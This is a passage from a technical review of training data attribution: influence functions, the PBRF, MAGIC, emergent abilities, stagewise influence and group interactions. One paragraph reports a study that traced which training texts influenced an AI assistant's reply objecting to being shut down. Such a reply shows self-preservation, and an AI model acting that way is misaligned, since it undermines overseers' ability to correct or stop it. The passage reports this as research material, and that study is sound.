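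Basu and colleagues also tried ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, and found correlations below 0.15. They doubted whether retraining could serve as the ground truth at that scale. When they trained the model for two more passes on all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one image.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues replied that the tests may have caused much of the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition.

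They also warned that rank correlation can hide large errors. In two of their cases the correlation was about 0.85, but the predictions matched the true effects apart from scale in one and clearly didn't in the other. They then tracked the test loss while continuing to train without one training example. On Iris it settled smoothly, but on the digits it jumped around, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. Influence functions estimate how that minimum shifts, so they can't predict where the network goes after leaving it.

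The reply is convincing about Iris, although Epifano and colleagues retrained only the top layer, which may have hidden some of the effect of depth. It is less convincing about larger networks, where their own correlations also fell sharply with size. They conclude that the flawed tests give no reason to call influence functions uninformative, but those tests also give no evidence that the scores are right.

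### The quantity that influence functions do track

Bae and colleagues had already offered a better explanation in 2022. They divided the distance between retraining and an influence estimate into five parts, each of which comes from changing one thing:

- **Warm-start gap:** the formula describes retraining from the finished weights, while the usual definition starts again from the beginning.
- **Proximity gap:** damping keeps the weights close to where they were.
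- **Non-convergence gap:** if training stopped early, retraining from the finished weights also trains the model for longer, and this improves it on examples that have nothing to do with the removal.
- **Linearisation error:** the formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- **Solver error:** the product with the inverse Hessian is only approximate.

The researchers measured each part by training versions of the model between the two extremes and comparing their outputs. The first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement in every kind of neural network they tested. Linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller in most of them. In a two-layer transformer language model, the largest part was the non-convergence gap. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even with a perfect solver, because the formula estimates something other than the effect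 of retraining.

Bae and colleagues call that other quantity the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To find it for an example z, start from the trained weights θˢ and look for the weights that minimise

(1/N) Σ D(new predictions on zᵢ, old predictions on zᵢ) − (1/N) L(z; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a prediction has moved. The first term keeps the model's predictions close to what they were, the second raises its loss on z, and the third keeps the weights close to their original values. The PBRF therefore describes how a trained model changes when its loss on one example is raised slightly.

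The comparison below uses handwritten-digit classifiers. Each number is the rank correlation between the influence estimates and the measured change in test loss.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

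Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples in each experiment, so the correlation would have a standard error of about 0.23 if there were no relationship. The correlations in the first column are compatible with either no relationship or a modest one. Some of the disagreement may also come from noise in retraining. But the correlations with the PBRF are far too high to be due to chance.

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, and that it is sometimes preferable because it leaves out the effect of training for longer. It is less suitable for tracing the origin of an ability. A document might have helped an ability form early in training, and the finished model might keep that ability even if we raise or lower its loss on that document. The PBRF would then be close to zero even though the document had helped the ability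 form.

Schioppa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the mathematics of training. They proved that the formula doesn't need a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl). As long as the Hessian is invertible, reweighting an example creates a new stationary point near the old one, and the formula correctly gives its rate of change. But nothing guarantees that retraining leads there. They also derived a limit on how far apart two runs can drift when their losses differ slightly. If S is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far, the distance between the weights is at most

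C ε S (1 + exp(2AS)),

where C and A are constants that depend on the loss. The limit grows exponentially with S, so a straight-line prediction that is accurate after a few steps may be useless after many.

Actual runs also diverged exponentially, which suggests that this limit is not far too pessimistic. Schioppa and colleagues observed this in BERT, an early language model, and in an image classifier when they gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training with the same batches in the same order. To test how the divergence affected the predictions, they then reduced the weight of one example at a time, using 32 training examples and 16 test examples, and repeated this with nine different selections of examples. For BERT, influence scores predicted the changes in loss well for a few steps, but the correlation soon fell and stayed around zero. For the image classifier, the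 correlation was lower from the start and declined steadily.

They concluded that influence scores predict the effects of brief fine-tuning, and used this to fix model errors. When a model got a test example wrong, they corrected the labels of the most influential training examples and fine-tuned the model on them for up to 50 steps. In BERT, this fixed many more errors than relabelling random examples did, but in the image classifier it fixed only about 2% more.

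### Influence in large language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, by a team at Anthropic, applied EK-FAC to pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with at most about 300 million in earlier work. For each query, such as a prompt and a completion, the team looked for the training sequences that would most raise the completion's probability.

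Influence roughly followed a power law across training sequences, with a small fraction of the data accounting for most of the total. However, Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) notes that the influence of any one sequence was much smaller than the information content of a typical sentence. If the model had been reciting a passage, one sequence should have accounted for nearly all of the text. So even for single outputs, the estimates don't point to a handful of responsible documents.

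The kind of text with the most influence changed with scale. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 sequences shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were about unrelated topics like church history. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top 20 shared few words with the query and included a story about a lonely computer and another about a man struggling to survive in a desert. The researchers then translated the query into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the same top ten English sequences. Their influence was considerably stronger in the larger models. The pattern was the same for a maths word problem. The top text for the small model merely contained the word "clip", while the top text for the large model was a worked solution to a similar problem.

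This abstraction had one surprising limit. A training sequence had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. When the researchers reversed the order, the sequence's influence fell to nearly zero.

These results suggest that larger models draw on more abstract similarities, but they are estimates that the team checked against the PBRF, not against retraining. The calculation covered only the models' multilayer perceptron layers and left out the attention heads. The team also searched only a fraction of the corpus, so it probably missed some sequences with more influence than those it reports. Most importantly for emergent abilities, the team warns that influence functions probably fail to capture "the formation of complex circuits", because they describe small changes around the trained weights. Induction heads are a circuit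 of this kind, so a low influence score is weak evidence that a document did not help to form them.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave a mostly negative answer for two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral. The study measured how often the most influential training example belonged to the same category as the test example. For sentences labelled by emotion, three gradient-based methods succeeded 27% to 44% of the time, while a much simpler method that compares the models' internal representations of the two texts succeeded about 90% of the time. On arithmetic problems, all the methods succeeded at least 94% of the time.

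This test treats examples of the same category as the influential ones, which favours any method that looks for similar text, so it doesn't test causation directly. The study partly addresses this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. For emotions and a grammar task, the simple method's examples produced better models. This shows that they were more useful for training, but not what effect removing them would have had.

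The study gives three reasons for the failures. The first is that damping can outweigh the Hessian. If the curvature is small compared with λ, the damped inverse is nearly the same in every direction, and the formula reduces to a product of two gradients. This would explain why methods with and without the Hessian gave similar results. The second is that it's hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The third is that changes in weights may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.24% to 91%, while harmless examples left it below 1%, yet both moved the weights by the same distance. But this is weak evidence against influence functions. They multiply the change in weights by the gradient of the test loss, so two changes of the same length can have very different effects if they point in different directions.

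### Measuring success with the linear datamodeling score

Much of this argument was about how to test the scores. Most recent work avoids the difficulty of measuring single removals by removing many examples at once. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) does this as follows:

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, each of which leaves out the same fraction, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on a test text.
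3. Predict each model's loss by adding up the attribution scores of the examples that its subset left out.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, then average over many test texts.

A score of 1 means the predictions rank the subsets in the correct order, and random predictions score around 0. Subsets have larger effects than single examples, so noise is less of a problem. But the score depends only on the order, so predictions that are all ten times too large can still score 1.

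Random subsets are also a poor test of redundancy. Suppose any one of ten documents is enough to teach a skill. If each subset leaves out a random 1% of the data, the chance that all ten are missing is about 1 in 10²⁰. An attribution method could therefore score close to 1 without being tested on a model trained on none of the ten.

### Repairs since 2025

Recent methods each relax some of the original assumptions. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) addresses the solver error. It also describes an alternative to the Hessian called unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through every training step, so it doesn't require the model to have converged.

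*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) makes this calculation exact. It computes the metagradient, the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to the weight of each training example. The method starts from the final model and works backwards through training. At each step, it calculates how the update depended on the examples in the batch, adds the result to those examples' scores, and carries the derivative back to the model's parameters before the update. This accounts for the path that training followed, and it doesn't assume that the model reached a minimum or use an inverse Hessian.

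Ilyas and Engstrom also tried to predict how one specific model would have turned out on different data. They fixed the starting weights and data order to remove the random variation between runs. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the older methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing.

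This is strong evidence that bad estimates caused much of the earlier failure, at least in training runs of this kind. But the language-model experiments covered only fine-tuning, which starts from a model that already has most of its abilities. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the metagradient only slightly, and many standard training procedures aren't smooth. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the attribution from there, but then the documents in those first steps receive no score. In the small models of *MathaMAGICal*, MAGIC predicted retraining well only over short stretches. *MathaMAGICal* lists sign changes between training stages and interactions within groups among the known obstacles.

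The method also needs a separate metagradient for each test text, and each one takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. An ability shows up only across many test texts, so studying one requires many metagradients. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) presents a method intended to recover the metagradients for many test texts together.

Results from a single fixed seed don't show how much is specific to that run. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the scores over several seeds. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) makes the randomness part of the definition. It predicts how removing examples shifts the probability distribution of models that training could produce. This makes sense even if the loss has many minima, whereas the original formula requires a single best set of weights.

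All of these methods take a derivative at the full dataset and extend it in a straight line. In Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments, the LDS fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, and they attribute this to curvature in how the model responds to the weights of its examples. Even an exact derivative can't correct for this curvature. Without second-order terms for pairs of examples, the prediction also assumes that the effects of removing each example add up. If either of two documents is enough to teach a skill, both have a derivative near zero, so the formula predicts almost no effect from removing both.

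## Sudden abilities and smooth losses

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. For example, a model may be unable to add three-digit numbers at one size but able to at the next. This doesn't rule out that particular documents taught it to add. A sudden jump on a graph can come from how researchers score the answers, and even a real jump inside the model is little evidence of how many documents caused it.

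### Definitions of emergence

Under the most widely used definition, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until they reached 13 billion parameters.

This definition compares models of different sizes and doesn't mention data. The Pythia models were all trained on the same documents in the same order, so if only the larger ones have an ability, the data can't explain the difference between them. The ability may still depend on particular data that only larger models can learn from, such as the maths problems in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment.

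*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) proposes a stricter definition from the study of complex systems. Under this definition, a system must reorganise so that a new, often shorter description predicts its behaviour without the microscopic details. A jump in a test score isn't enough to show that this has happened.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mainly from the choice of metric. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a partly correct answer. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens instead, performance improved smoothly with model size. Testing on more problems also showed that the small models' accuracy was above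 chance.

Suppose a question has a ten-token answer and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, accuracy is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, accuracy rises from about 0.001 to 0.35 to 0.90.

Two hypothetical documents have effects that stay constant throughout training. Document A adds 0.1 to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of each correct token, and document B adds 0.001 to the log-probability, log p, of each correct token.

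| p | Accuracy | Gain from A (percentage points) | Gain from B (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 0.9 | 0.91 |

Document A's effect on accuracy is tiny early in training, largest when p is about 0.91, and small again late in training. Document B adds a constant to the log-probability, which multiplies accuracy by a constant of about 1.01, so its effect keeps growing as accuracy rises. Early in training, both effects are hard to detect from accuracy. With 1,000 test questions and p = 0.5, we would expect about 1.0 correct answers without document A and 1.6 with it, a difference too small to detect in a single test.

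### Why attribution needs a smooth target

Influence functions can't use all-or-nothing accuracy because they multiply by the gradient of the quantity being measured. If a model always outputs its most probable token, a tiny change to its weights almost never changes the answer, so the gradient of accuracy is zero and so is every document's score. At the point where the answer flips, the gradient doesn't exist.

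Ilyas and Engstrom define attribution as predicting any single number measured on the trained model, so researchers can choose a smooth one, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. Their exact method also needs the training procedure to be smooth. A common update rule divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, and the slope of a square root grows without limit near zero. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant under the root.

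Methods that learn from retrained models don't need gradients, but researchers often use a smooth target anyway. For example, *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* fits its predictions to the log-probability of the correct final answer and records accuracy separately.

This substitution loses information about the wrong answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied this in five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation between training compute and the correct answer's log-probability was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they instead measured the correct answer's share of the probability given to the listed choices, the correlation was that high for only about 40% of the questions, because the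 probabilities of the wrong choices change much less predictably as models improve.

A document might raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.3 and that of one wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.4. The model then gets the question wrong because of this document, but a score based on the correct answer's log-probability would count the document as helpful. The difference between the two answers' log-probabilities would be a better target, but using it requires knowing in advance which wrong answer matters.

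### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

Later work found jumps that a change of metric doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved checkpoints on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. Accuracy and two continuous metrics all began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggested that sudden jumps can come from random variation between training runs, an explanation that fits neither side of the debate very well. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, even under a continuous measure of error. The share of successful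 runs rose fairly gradually with size. A researcher who trains one model per size may see a sudden jump because the smaller model came from the failing group and the larger one from the successful group.

Changing the data had a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of a pretrained 0.5-billion-parameter model, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all of them did about as well as guessing or better. The models were mostly relearning a format, so this is weak evidence about how knowledge first forms, but the results do show that adding more data of one identifiable kind can raise scores from near zero to about the level of guessing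 or better.

This also suggests how a single document could contribute to a sudden ability. It might raise the share of training runs that gain the ability from, say, 50% to 50.1%. Its average effect would be small and smooth, even though each run either gains the ability or doesn't.

There is also evidence of sudden change inside models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examined Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. A jump in probability could still hide earlier progress, such as a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand. But copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the gain, so the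 change in those patterns probably caused the jump.

A change that looks sudden from one checkpoint to the next can still span a lot of training data. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the model trains on about 2.1 billion tokens between them, equivalent to well over a million documents of a thousand words each.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. According to the survey, it is an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

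### From a sudden jump to a diffuse cause

The argument that no document caused a sudden ability treats three separate claims as one: performance changes abruptly, the mechanism behind it forms abruptly, and the cause of that mechanism is spread thinly over many documents. The first claim does not imply the second, and the second does not imply the third.

An abrupt curve can come from a mechanism that forms gradually. The best-known example is grokking, which Barez and colleagues describe in small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face). The network soon gets its training problems right but does no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then its accuracy on them rises sharply. Researchers worked out the algorithm that the finished network used and found that the circuit implementing it had been growing throughout the plateau. Accuracy jumped when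 this circuit was complete and the network lost the components that had memorised the training problems.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that, conversely, a smooth loss curve can be the sum of many sudden improvements at different times. They tracked the loss on individual examples and split each change in loss among directions in the model's weight space. In a model learning three-digit addition, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed only the position of each digit, while grouping them by the split curves also revealed the skill of carrying a digit. A smooth average loss is therefore poor evidence that the model's underlying mechanisms formed gradually.

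A mechanism that forms abruptly can still be caused by one or a few documents. Suppose only one document in a corpus demonstrates a particular cipher, and the model trains on it many times. That document would be the cause of the circuit for decoding the cipher, even though the circuit might form within a few hundred steps. Gradual changes can come from many documents. A model's average loss falls smoothly during most of training, and nearly every document probably contributes a little to the decline.

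The timing of a jump doesn't show which data caused it, either. Induction heads form in a short window, but Chen and colleagues found that the data that most influenced these heads was spread evenly over training.

### Influence that changes during training

A document's influence may depend on the stage of training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) predicted this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* using singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weight settings compute the same function.

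The theory treats training as Bayesian learning, in which the data make some regions of weights more probable than others. After n examples, a region with average loss L and complexity λ has a score of roughly nL + λ log n, and the region with the lowest score gets most of the probability. Early on, a simple region can have the lowest score despite a fairly high loss. But nL grows faster than λ log n, so a more complex region with a lower loss eventually becomes more probable.

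Lee, Smith and colleagues measure the influence between two examples by how their losses vary together across the probable weights. If the losses tend to fall together, giving one example more weight helps the model on the other. This covariance needs no inverse Hessian, so they can calculate it at any checkpoint. While probability is moving from region U to region V, the covariance has two parts. One is the average covariance within each region. The other is

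π_U π_V (a_U − a_V)(b_U − b_V),

where π_U and π_V are the probabilities of the regions, and a and b are the average losses on the two examples in each region. If the move lowers one loss by 2 and the other by 3, this part equals 1.5 when the regions are equally probable, but only about 0.06 when one has 99% of the probability. If the move lowers one loss and raises the other, it is negative. Influence can therefore peak at a transition, and it can change sign.

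One test of this used a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight living things. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Early on, the dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow, since both are animals. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, the same example made it worse on the sparrow. The influence between examples peaked as the network learned each distinction.

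Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern over time. The team had chosen the settings of their influence estimate to match the retraining results, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. But the changes of sign also appear in the retraining results alone and in an exact derivation for this network. The team also removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different times. Removing it around pass 3,000 did the most harm to learning about the cat, while removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most.

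The evidence from language models is about classes of tokens, not individual documents. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, training on opening brackets improved predictions of closing brackets very early on, and vice versa. Each then made predictions of the other worse as the model learned to tell them apart. The influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern began growing around step 128 and peaked around step 30,000. The team estimated these influences but didn't check them by retraining Pythia.

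They did run an experiment on an even smaller model, with 3 million parameters. In each of five runs, they multiplied the loss on repeated patterns by four for a single 500-step window. All the runs had the same starting weights and data order. Without this upweighting, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Upweighting around step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, in one case by step 5,000, while upweighting in the first 1,500 steps delayed or disrupted them. This is good evidence that timing matters, but one run per window can't show exactly when upweighting starts to help.

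### What a score at the final checkpoint misses

A document can help an ability form and still have an influence score close to zero for the finished model. Suppose a model normally gains an ability at step 5,000, but gains it at step 5,200 if a certain document is missing from the training data. At step 5,100, only the model trained with the document has the ability, but by the end of training the two models may be identical. An influence score of zero would then be correct for the finished model, even though the document made the ability appear 200 steps earlier.

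Adding up a document's influence over the whole training run doesn't fully solve this. A document that helps by 3 units early and harms by 3 units later has a total of zero, the same as a document that never mattered. Lee, Smith and colleagues accept that such a total may correctly describe the cumulative effect, but point out that it can hide what the document did at each stage.

Explaining how an ability formed requires a target smooth enough to show progress before accuracy changes. It also requires scores from around the time the ability appeared, which *MathaMAGICal* calculates for arithmetic. Averaging these scores over seeds is harder than averaging final scores, because the same ability can appear thousands of steps apart in different runs. An average at a fixed step could mix runs that have the ability with runs that don't, blurring a peak or cancelling a change of sign. It would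 make more sense to align the runs by when each one gained the ability.

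## Individual effects and group effects

A leave-one-out effect measures what a document contributes when every other document stays in the training data. If an ability depends on thousands of documents, removing them together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects, so scoring every document separately may reveal little about where the ability came from.

### Three toy cases

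In each of these cases, the effect of a removal is the drop in the model's score, and there is no noise.

In the additive case, a model learns the answers to 3 questions on a 100-question test from document A and the answers to 5 others from document B.

| Training data | Correct answers | Effect of the removal |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 18 | – |
| A removed | 15 | 3 |
| B removed | 13 | 5 |
| Both removed | 10 | 8 |

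The separate effects add up to the group effect of 8.

In the redundant case, the model has a skill (score 1) if its training data contain at least 20 of 100 similar documents, and otherwise lacks it (score 0).

| Documents removed | Documents left | Score | Group effect | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
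| 81 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every leave-one-out effect is 0, yet removing 81 documents destroys the skill. Once 80 are gone, each of the remaining 20 has an effect of 1, although the documents themselves have not changed.

In the complementary case, the skill requires two documents, such as one that gives the key to a cipher and another that explains how to use it.

| Training data | Score | Effect of the removal |
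|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | – |
| A removed | 0 | 1 |
| B removed | 0 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 1 |

The separate effects add up to 2, but there was only 1 point to lose.

Real training data can combine these patterns. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* analyses tasks for which a model needs at least one source from each of several sets. Each source is a substitute for others in its set and a complement to sources in the other sets.

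### Adding up influence scores

The influence formula is linear in the training gradients, so a group's score is always the sum of its members' scores. The actual effect of removing the group can differ from that sum, even in a very simple model. For example, the one-weight model that learns the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 learns a weight of 4. Removing the 4 from the data changes nothing, and removing the 10 lowers the mean by 1.5. But removing both lowers it by 2, because without the 10 the mean is 2.5, and removing the 4 then lowers it to 2.

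Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters in practice in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regression on five datasets, including hospital records, emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Most groups contained similar examples, such as a cluster of images, because removing these should change the model most and make the formula least accurate. Even so, summed influence ranked the groups in nearly the same order as retraining did, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, although the sums were often far too small.

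The formula underestimates the effect of removing a group because it still includes the group's contribution to the curvature of the loss. Removing the group lowers the curvature, so the weights move further than the formula predicts. Recalculating the curvature without the group made the predictions much more accurate on most of the datasets.

Koh and colleagues could not fully explain the high correlations. They constructed artificial data on which summed influence had the wrong sign, and their theory allowed much larger errors than they found in real data. Their groups varied a hundredfold in size, which may have raised the correlations by making the groups easier to rank. They tested only models whose loss has a single minimum, and left open whether the pattern would hold for neural networks.

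### Adding pairwise terms

The formula can include interactions if it is extended to second order, as Basu, You and Feizi (2019) did for a model's weights in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*. If a group makes up a share p of the data, their correction grows roughly with p², so it is negligible for one document in a billion but can be large for a quarter of the corpus. They also accounted for the fact that each remaining example counts for more once a group is removed. In the example with five numbers, their formula correctly predicts that removing the 4 and the 10 lowers the mean by 2.

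For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the correction usually improved the correlation with retraining by more than 40% when over 36% of the data was removed at random. For groups of images of the same digit, it helped even when the groups were small. But in a neural network with two hidden layers, the original and corrected formulas both underestimated the effects, and neither correlated significantly with them.

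Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, applied the second-order expansion to the test loss instead of the weights. They start from the usual estimate of how far the weights move when a group S leaves a dataset of N examples:

δ ≈ (1/N) Σ uᵢ, where uᵢ = H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ; θ̂).

Let f be the test loss, and let H_f be its own Hessian, as distinct from the Hessian H of the training loss. To second order, the change in f is

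f(θ̂ + δ) − f(θ̂) ≈ ∇fᵀδ + ½ δᵀ H_f δ.

Substituting the first expression into the second gives

(1/N) Σᵢ ∇fᵀuᵢ + (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ κ(i, j), where κ(i, j) = uᵢᵀ H_f uⱼ.

The first part is the usual sum of influence scores. The second adds a term for every pair of examples in the group, including each example paired with itself.

The self-pairs alone can greatly reduce large errors. In the five-number example, the original formula predicted that removing the 10 would give a test loss of −0.7, which is impossible. The new term adds half the square of the predicted shift in the weight, ½ × 1.2² = 0.72, which raises the prediction to 0.02. The actual loss is 0.125.

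When the test loss curves upwards in every direction, the sign of κ depends on how the two examples move the weights. If they move the weights in similar directions, as near-duplicates do, κ is positive and the loss after removing both is higher than the sum predicts. Removing two similar helpful documents therefore does more harm than their separate scores suggest, as in the redundant toy case. If the directions are opposite, κ is negative and the loss is lower than the sum predicts. If the directions are unrelated, κ is near zero and the effects roughly add.

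The second part depends on the square of the movement, so adding documents reverses the sign of only the first part. Adding two similar helpful documents together therefore improves the model by less than the sum of their separate scores.

In classification, the sign also depends on the labels. For binary logistic regression, Heo and colleagues proved that

κ(a, b) = (σₐ − yₐ)(σ_b − y_b) × (similarity of the inputs),

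where σ is the predicted probability and y is the label, 0 or 1. Two similar inputs with the same label have a positive κ, so they are redundant. Two similar inputs with different labels have a negative κ, because together they show the model where the boundary between the classes lies.

This formula still assumes that each example moves the weights independently of the others. It predicts that removing the 4 and the 10 lowers the mean by 1.2, but the mean actually falls by 2. The formula corrects for curvature in the test loss, while Basu and colleagues corrected for the response of the weights.

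### Tests against retraining and on Llama

Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining on six combinations of dataset and model. The models were logistic regression, small fully connected networks and the image classifier ResNet-9. Each group was a randomly chosen example and its nearest neighbours, 400 examples in most cases, and they retrained each model from scratch without each of 50 groups. The additive formula should be least accurate for groups of similar examples, and because the groups were equal in size, the estimates couldn't rank them by size alone.

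The pairwise term gave the highest rank correlation in all six combinations. It improved on summed influence by up to 0.67, and its correlation was clearly positive even where that of summed influence was close to zero. The largest gains are well beyond chance, even with only 50 groups. Also adding the older second-order correction changed little in some cases and lowered the correlation considerably in others. Heo and colleagues attribute this to expanding the weights, which may not change smoothly with the data when the loss has many minima.

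They then used the formula to choose instruction data (examples of requests and good responses) for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven tasks, they chose 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000, picking one at a time and penalising candidates that resembled those already chosen. The table shows the models' scores after fine-tuning, averaged over five seeds. The last column gives the best score among three other selection methods. Two of these compare the meaning of texts, and the third compares the directions of their gradients.

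| Task | Random choice | Summed influence | With pairwise term | Best of three others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 46.8 | 19.4 | 52.7 | 58.4 |
| AQuA (maths) | 24.7 | 20.6 | 30.9 | 24.7 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 56.5 | 48.7 | 63.4 | 62.1 |
| PIQA (common sense) | 77.5 | 77.4 | 79.4 | 77.4 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 71.8 |
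| SQuAD (reading) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 | 76.7 |

The pairwise method did best on five of the seven tasks, though by very little on ARC-Easy. Summed influence, which differs only in lacking the pairwise term, did worse than random selection on six tasks. In smaller experiments on images, summed influence had selected examples from only a few classes.

This is good evidence that interactions matter when choosing data, but weaker evidence that the formula measures them accurately in a large language model. The team didn't remove groups and retrain at this scale. The comparison also lacked a method that simply selects varied, high-scoring examples, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from variety alone. The experiment tested only fine-tuning, not pretraining.

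### The top-ranked documents may be the wrong group

The documents with the highest individual scores may not form the group that matters most to an ability. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that selecting the top-scoring documents ignores interactions and produces redundant sets. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that this method can fail even in linear regression with exact leave-one-out effects.

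One cause is what they call amplification, in which a group's effect exceeds the sum of its members' effects. Suppose a regression dataset contains c copies of one example, and let h be the leverage of each copy, meaning how strongly its own label pulls the model's prediction for it. The effect of removing all the copies, divided by the effect of removing one, is

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch).

If an example appears ten times and each copy has a leverage of 0.09, removing all ten copies changes the model 91 times as much as removing one. Ranking examples by their individual effects could therefore place all ten copies low, even though removing them together changes the model more than removing any other ten examples.

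The opposite problem is cancellation. Removing either of two examples might raise a prediction, but removing both might raise it less than removing just one. The top two examples would then be a worse choice for removal than the top one.

Hu and colleagues tested a partial solution that removes the most influential example, refits the model, recalculates every score and repeats. In their experiments on regression, classification and a small neural network, this method found groups with more influence than those found by a fixed ranking. They also proved that it handles cancellation between two examples when the best pair includes the most influential single example.

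But this procedure can't find a redundant group. Suppose either document A or document B is enough for a skill worth 10 points, while C and D are worth 1 point each. The procedure removes C and then D, for a total effect of 2 points. It never removes A and B together, because removing either one alone has no effect.

### Two mistaken inferences

When documents are redundant, each one's score can be near zero even if the documents matter as a group. A low score may correctly predict that removing one document would change nothing, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing all the similar documents.

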